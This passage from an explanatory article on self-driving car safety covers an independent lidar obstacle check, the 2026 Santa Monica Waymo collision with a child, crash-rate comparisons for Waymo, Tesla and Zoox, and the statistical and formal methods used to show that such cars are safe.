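For each vertical column of lidar points, the program starts with the road just ahead of the car and calculates the slope from one point to the next. On a flat road the slope stays close to zero. If it changes by more than 10 degrees, the program marks that point and those above it as an obstacle. It doesn't classify the object, so it doesn't need training examples of mattresses or deer.

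The program then looks for each obstacle in the main software's list of detected objects. If an obstacle is missing from the list and the car could hit it within the time the car needs to stop, the program brakes.

Because the geometry is simple, the researchers could calculate how tall an obstacle has to be for the program to detect it at a given distance. The calculation assumes clear air and surfaces that reflect the laser. They used it to find the highest speed at which the car can always stop for a stationary obstacle:

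v = √((aL)² + 2aD) − aL

Here D is the distance available for stopping, a is the deceleration and L is the delay before braking. For an obstacle 75 cm tall and a lidar with 32 rows of beams, they calculated a limit of about 40 mph, assuming a delay of only a hundredth of a second. With a delay of half a second, the same formula gives 32 mph.

Bansal and colleagues tested the detection program on 16 clear-weather scenes from Waymo's public recordings, with 7,565 labelled obstacles that posed a risk of collision. An automatic comparison found 163 possible misses. They checked these by hand and blamed 153 on inaccurate labels. In the other ten, the program had detected a vehicle but split it into two pieces, so none of the 163 was a real miss.

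This is a very good result for vehicles and people in clear weather, although many of the 7,565 are probably repeat scans of the same objects. It is much weaker evidence about debris, because an obstacle had to be nearly half a metre tall to be sure of detection at the lidar's full range of 75 m, and most tyre fragments and metal bars are not that tall.

The researchers also put a stopped vehicle in the path of a simulated car and deleted it from the main software's output. The car with the independent check had the same results as a car that braked fully from the start when it was below the calculated speed limit, but it crashed more often above that limit.

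### The price in false alarms

The independent check brakes for obstacles the main software has missed, so its false alarms add to the main software's. In one simulation, the check slowed the car for an obstacle in the next lane before the main software detected it. Bansal and colleagues report some extra braking but give no false alarm rate, so their results don't show whether drivers would tolerate the check on real roads.

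A check that misses many hazards can still be useful, provided it rarely raises a false alarm. Suppose the main software misses 1% of hazards and raises false alarms 1% of the time, while the check misses 10% of hazards but raises false alarms only 0.01% of the time. If their errors are independent, adding the check cuts the car's missed hazards from 1% to 0.1% and raises its false alarms only from 1% to 1.01%. An engineer could aim for this by making the check respond only to large, solid objects directly in the car's path, such as a parked truck.

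Independence is harder to achieve in a car with only cameras. Tesla could run a second program on the same images, but glare would affect both.

The check in Perception Simplex also stops braking as soon as the main software detects the obstacle, even if the car then hits it. The researchers give the example of a deer that jumps into the road. Hitting the deer may be less harmful than causing a collision with another vehicle, and the check can't compare the two. It therefore doesn't protect against obstacles that the main software detects but misjudges. It would probably not have braked in Tempe, where Uber's software had detected the woman but predicted her path wrongly, or for the utility pole in Phoenix.

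A stricter check would brake for anything solid in the car's path, regardless of the main software's output. It would probably have stopped the Waymo car before it hit the pole, but it would also stop for leaves, paper bags and overhanging branches. At 8 mph a needless stop does little harm, so a strict check makes sense in alleys and car parks. At 65 mph, the check would have to ignore many small objects, including some that could damage the car, to avoid braking too often.

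## How safe are these cars, and can anyone show that one will never hit an obstacle?

No company can promise that its cars will never hit anyone, because a person can step in front of a car that is too close to stop. In January 2026 a Waymo robotaxi hit a nine-year-old girl who ran into the road near her school. A company can only make such collisions rare, and it then needs a way to show how rare they are.

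### People hidden by parked cars

Suppose a child runs out from behind a parked van at 3 m/s. The car can't detect her until she passes the side of the van. She then has to cross the gap, g, between the van and the car's path. To be sure of not hitting her, the car must have stopped by the time she gets there. It needs t + v/a seconds to stop, so if she runs at speed u, the gap has to be at least

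g = u·(t + v/a)

The table assumes a delay of 0.5 s and braking at 7 m/s².

| Car's speed | Time to stop | Gap needed |
|---|---|---|
| 5 mph | 0.8 s | 2.5 m |
| 10 mph | 1.1 s | 3.4 m |
| 17 mph | 1.6 s | 4.8 m |
| 25 mph | 2.1 s | 6.3 m |

On many city streets the gap is only about a metre. The child crosses it in a third of a second, before the brakes come on, so even 5 mph is too fast to guarantee her safety. At that speed a five-mile trip would take an hour.

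Such collisions are rare because the child has to appear when the car is only a few metres away. Slowing down makes them even rarer and less severe, and a car can do this where a hidden child is likely, such as outside a school in the morning.

### The child in Santa Monica

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives the fullest public account of the January collision, though it is preliminary. At about 8:30 a.m. on 23 January, an empty Waymo car had just dropped off a passenger at an elementary school in Santa Monica, California, and turned into the next street. The girl got out of the last of five vehicles queueing in the oncoming lane and ran across the road, passing between that vehicle and the Chevrolet Suburban in front. The Waymo car was travelling at 17 mph and braked, but hit her near its right headlight. She fell, then walked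 to the kerb with minor injuries.

Waymo said its system detected the child and slowed the car, according to The Washington Times (2026). McGraw Hill's *Child Hit by Waymo Self-Driving Car* (2026), a summary of press coverage, puts the car's speed when it hit her at less than 6 mph. An impact at 6 mph has about an eighth of the energy of one at 17 mph. If the car braked at 7 m/s², slowing from 17 to 6 mph took 3.6 m. At 17 mph, a car covers that distance in under half a second, so a driver who reacted half a second later would have reached the same spot still going 17 mph.

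The car reacted quickly, but it may still have been going too fast for the place. For equally hard braking, the distance needed is proportional to the drop in the square of the speed, which is 17² − 6², or 253, for slowing from 17 to 6 mph and 15², or 225, for stopping from 15 mph. A car that began braking that hard at the same spot from 15 mph would have stopped just short of the girl. She came from the car's left and had almost crossed in front of it, so a little more time might also have let her get clear.

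The speed limit where the car hit her was 25 mph, but a 15 mph zone had ended about 12 m earlier. Santa Monica Next's *NTSB Offers Initial Assessment of Waymo Crash Near Grant Elementary* argues that the car was probably breaking the lower limit moments before. That is possible, since a car at 17 mph covers 12 m in 1.6 s. But this car had just turned at a stop sign and may still have been speeding up. The NTSB has not published the car's speed inside the 15 mph zone.

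NHTSA opened its own investigation on 28 January into whether the car showed appropriate caution, given the other children, crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles nearby. These warnings were in plain view, although the girl was hidden. Neither agency appears to have announced a conclusion by early December 2026.

### Waymo's crash record

Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by the end of June 2026, in and around Phoenix, San Francisco, Los Angeles, Austin and Atlanta. It compares its number of crashes with the number it estimates human drivers would have over the same distance. The human rates come from police reports in the same areas, with more weight on the districts where Waymo drives most. Waymo raises the human rate for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police.

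In the table, the last column gives the range of reductions that chance alone would allow, calculated from the counts.

| Type of crash | Expected from human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% | 85–99% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% | 77–85% |
| Any injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Pedestrian injured | 93 | 7 | 93% | 84–97% |
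| Injury in a single-vehicle crash | 72 | 2 | 97% | 90% to over 99% |
| Injury in a front-to-rear crash | 169 | 88 | 48% | 36–58% |

The single-vehicle row comes closest to measuring how often cars hit fixed obstacles, and the self-driving cars' result there is very good. But many of the human crashes in that row probably involve drivers who were drunk, asleep or speeding when they left the road, so the result reflects more than the ability to detect a wall.

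Teoh and colleagues independently compared Waymo's cars with human drivers, though they relied on Waymo's own mileage figures. They read the description of every crash up to the end of 2024 and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. Waymo's cars had 64 such crashes over about 50 million miles, a rate 68% lower than that of human drivers, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. The rate was 35% lower in San Francisco and 76% lower in Phoenix. It was 3% higher in Austin, but the cars had driven very few miles there.

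Waymo's cars were 91% less likely to run into the back of another vehicle, but only 40% less likely to be hit from behind. The second figure is uncertain enough that there may be no difference. Needless braking may partly explain why that figure is smaller, although the study doesn't test this.

On 24 September 2026 Waymo called the data "unequivocal" and wrote that at least 841 people had avoided injury. The percentage reduction in injury crashes is much better supported than the number of people. Teoh and colleagues used stricter definitions of an injury crash and found 1.49 per million miles for human drivers and 0.28 for Waymo. Waymo's own figures are 3.77 and 0.67. Both show a reduction of just over 80%, but over 271 million miles the stricter rates give about 330 fewer injury crashes, not 841.

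### Is the comparison fair?

David Zipper of the MIT Mobility Initiative, quoted by Fortune (2026), objected that nobody yet knows whether a robotaxi trip is more or less likely to end in a crash than "an equivalent one driven by a human". Waymo adjusts for location, but it can't adjust for the time of day because there is no suitable data on when people drive. It also can't compare its crash rate with that of taxi drivers because no public figures exist for them.

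The human average includes people who are drunk or looking at their phones, so a sober, attentive driver would be harder to beat. Waymo replies that it is measuring its effect on the roads as they are. That is reasonable, but it doesn't show that the cars drive as well as a good driver. In a study of insurance claims over 25 million miles, led by the reinsurer Swiss Re with Waymo's collaboration, Waymo's cars had 90% fewer injury claims than recent models driven by people. Using recent models removes the advantage of a newer car, but the study still didn't compare Waymo's cars with sober drivers alone.

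Empty cars also lower Waymo's injury figures, because nearly half the Waymo cars in the 64 crashes had nobody inside. Waymo points out that airbags deploy even in empty cars, and airbag crashes fell by as much as injury crashes did. This is a good answer for injuries in general, but the figure for serious injuries has another weakness. Waymo counts a crash as serious only after it obtains a police report confirming this, and three more confirmed cases would lower the reduction from 95% to 90%.

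The comparison also covers only ordinary streets, so it can't show how safe the cars are on freeways, where they drove into closed lanes in 2026.

### Few injuries, but strange collisions

A fleet can injure few people and still hit things that a competent driver would avoid. Waymo's recall over chains and gates covered 16 collisions in about two years, during which its cars drove roughly 50 million miles. That is about one collision per 3 million miles, or one every 260 years for a person who drives 12,000 miles a year. None of the 16 hurt anyone, so they don't appear in the injury figures. Human drivers, at the rate in Waymo's comparison, would have had nearly 190 injury crashes over the same distance.

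Self-driving cars and human drivers tend to make different mistakes. Robotaxis don't crash because of drinking or texting, and avoiding those crashes prevents far more harm than bumping a few chains can do. Injuries can therefore fall by 82% even if the cars sometimes drive into a chain across a car park exit, which a person who is awake and looking ahead would rarely do.

Minor collisions can still be a warning, because the harm depends partly on what the car hits and how fast. Teoh and colleagues found only one Waymo crash with a fixed object that was serious enough to report to the police, whereas human drivers would have had six or seven. With so few crashes, the true rate could be anywhere from 98% lower to 9% higher than the human rate.

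### Tesla and Zoox

Tesla's driverless record is much shorter. In July 2026 the company's AI chief cited 380,000 miles without a human supervisor and "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Tesla's first robotaxi safety report, released in October, covers about 3.1 million miles with no injuries and no airbag deployments, according to a machine-written summary, DoNews' *特斯拉发布无人驾驶网约车首份安全报告* (2026). Tesla estimated that human drivers would have had nine injury crashes and four crashes with airbag deployments.

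Tesla's purpose-built robotaxi, the Cybercab, had eight crashes in its first two months of service (Loynds, 2026, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports*). According to Webtekno's *Tesla'nın Robotaksileri İçin İlk İki Ay Pek de İyi Geçmedi*, four happened during driverless service at about 5 mph or less, and the two with reported injuries happened during high-speed tests with a test driver.

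The earlier record, with human monitors in the cars, was poor. Electrek listed nine crashes between July and November 2025 over roughly 500,000 miles, or one per 56,000 miles. Two were with fixed objects, and one of those caused a minor injury at 8 mph. Human drivers leave many minor crashes unreported, so a fair comparison needs a description of each crash. But Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla could withhold these descriptions as "confidential business information".

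In October 2026 NHTSA also began reviewing a petition alleging that Tesla's robotaxis break speed limits in active school zones. The petition cites videos but no crashes.

For Zoox, Amazon's robotaxi company, Teoh and colleagues counted 53 incidents from 2021 to 2024, ten of them possibly serious enough to report to the police. Zoox had not published the mileage needed to calculate a rate. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026) needs no mileage because it compares the mix of crash types across all the companies that report to NHTSA. This can show that a company has an unusually large share of one type of crash, but not how often its cars crash. Teoh and colleagues want every company to be required to report its mileage by month and location.

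### How many miles would be enough?

Suppose a fleet drives n miles without a certain kind of crash. If the true rate is r crashes per mile, the chance of such a clean record is

e^(−rn)

The probability of having no crashes falls to 5% when rn is about 3, where r is the crash rate and n is the amount of driving. A fleet with a rate above 3/n would have a more than 95% chance of at least one crash, so if a fleet has had none, 3/n is the 95% upper bound on its rate.

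Tesla, for example, reports no injury crashes in 3.1 million miles, over which it estimates human drivers would have had nine. The upper bound on the cars' injury crash rate is therefore 3/9, or a third of the human rate. For airbag crashes, the upper bound is three-quarters of the human rate. If Tesla's figures and its estimate of the human rate are right, this is real evidence that the cars injure fewer people, even over so few miles.

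Fatal crashes are far rarer. In the areas that Teoh and colleagues studied, human drivers were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over about 222 billion miles, or one per 45 million miles. The table shows how far a fleet must drive to show, with 95% confidence, that its rate is no higher than the human one. Each fatal crash the fleet is involved in increases the distance required.

| Fatal crashes so far | Miles to show a rate no higher than the human one | Miles to show half the human rate |
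|---|---|---|
| 0 | 136 million | 272 million |
| 1 | 215 million | 430 million |
| 2 | 286 million | 571 million |
| 3 | 352 million | 703 million |

Waymo doesn't publish a separate comparison for deaths because it considers its mileage too low. Human drivers would have had about six fatal crashes over the same 271 million miles. Waymo had three crashes in the most serious category, which includes any fatal ones. If two of those three were fatal, a fleet no safer than human drivers would still have two or fewer fatal crashes about 6% of the time, so luck could explain the result.

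Proving that a car can handle a particular rare object is harder still. Suppose a fleet meets a ladder in its lane once per 10 million miles. In 271 million miles it meets 27 ladders. If it avoids them all, the upper bound on its failure rate is 3/27, or 11%. More miles without a failure would lower the bound but never bring it to zero. The company also has to count every ladder the fleet met, including any that the software never detected.

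### Why updates weaken the evidence

These calculations assume that the car stays the same, but companies keep changing the software. Waymo had driven 170.7 million miles in its four largest areas by the end of 2025, according to *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026). Six months later the total for those areas was about 263 million, an increase of roughly 15 million miles a month.

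If Waymo released new software every month and counted each version's miles separately, a month without a fatal crash would show only that the version's fatal crash rate was below one per 5 million miles, which is nine times the human rate.

Discarding all the earlier miles would be too strict, because most updates leave most of the software unchanged. Waymo replies that its recent miles are a growing share of its total, and that researchers routinely pool data from different versions when they study features such as automatic emergency braking. But a change that makes a car avoid work zones more strongly may also alter how it escapes a drifting truck. The old miles are good evidence only if the new version behaves like the old one in the situations that matter, and the company has to show that in some other way.

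### Simulation and staged tests

A simulator lets engineers test new software before it carries anyone. Waymo reconstructed fatal crashes from Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82% of them when it replaced the other driver. The first result is partly expected, because a car that obeys the speed limit and stops at red lights will start few fatal crashes. The second is more informative, and it means the software failed to avoid about one crash in six in Waymo's own simulation.

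Engineers can rerun a case like Santa Monica thousands of times in a simulator, with the child running faster or appearing later. They can do the same with a chain or a mattress, but the simulator has to reproduce how a thin chain reflects a laser pulse, and somebody has to think of including the chain. Simulation can therefore show how the software handles rare objects that engineers already know about, but not how often a car will encounter ones they haven't thought of.

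Staged tests on a closed track use real sensors, brakes and objects, so they can reveal errors in the simulator. Each run takes time, and the 3/n bound applies too. If a car avoids the same ladder 60 times in a row, its failure rate for that ladder in those conditions is probably below 5%. The result may not hold at night or for a different object.

### Formal rules

Mathematical proof can cover situations that nobody has tested. In 2017 researchers at Mobileye proposed Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), a set of rules for keeping a safe distance and giving way. For a car following another, the minimum gap is

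d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)²/(2b_min) − v_f²/(2b_max)

Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, and ρ is the rear car's response time. The formula assumes that the rear car accelerates at no more than a during that time and then brakes at b_min or more, while the front car brakes at no more than b_max. If both cars are travelling at 65 mph, with ρ = 0.5 s, a = 2 m/s², b_min = 5 m/s² and b_max = 8 m/s², the gap must be at least 52 m. As long as the assumptions hold, the rear car can't hit the front one.

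RSS is meant to stop a car from causing a crash, which is a weaker guarantee than never being in one. Engineers have to choose the highest speed at which a hidden pedestrian might reasonably run out. If they choose 2 m/s and a child runs out at 3 m/s, the car can follow the rules and still hit her.

The proof also assumes that perception is correct. If the software hasn't detected a chain, the planner can't keep a safe distance from it, and if the software treats a utility pole as harmless, the planner may not avoid it. RSS can rule out some bad decisions about known objects, but it doesn't help the software recognise unfamiliar ones.

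Mobileye tries to reduce the testing needed by using perception systems with different sensors and testing each system separately. Showing that one system misses fewer than 1 in 10,000 hazards takes about 30,000 hazards without a miss. If two such systems fail independently, they both miss the same hazard fewer than 1 time in 100 million, which would take about 300 million hazards to show directly. The saving is much smaller if the systems tend to miss the same hazards.

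### Safety cases

A safety case is a written argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough to use. Waymo groups the possible hazards, sets criteria that each new version must meet, and checks the results before release. It also has the process analysed independently. The aim is an "absence of unreasonable risk", so a car can meet it and still hit something.

A safety case helps with rare objects mainly by making engineers write down their assumptions. If the argument relies on the map showing every hard road edge, a reviewer can ask what happens in an alley where the map omits one. If it relies on the fleet meeting few ladders, someone can count how many the fleet meets. But the argument will leave out any hazard that nobody thought of when writing it, and a reviewer may not notice the gap.

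Waymo's crash record is good evidence that its release process works well overall. But Waymo also used that process to release software whose cars later hit poles and chains and drove into floods and closed lanes, so approval doesn't prove that a version can handle the next unusual obstacle. When a car hits one, engineers have to correct the failed assumption as well as the software, then check whether the rest of the safety argument depended on that assumption.
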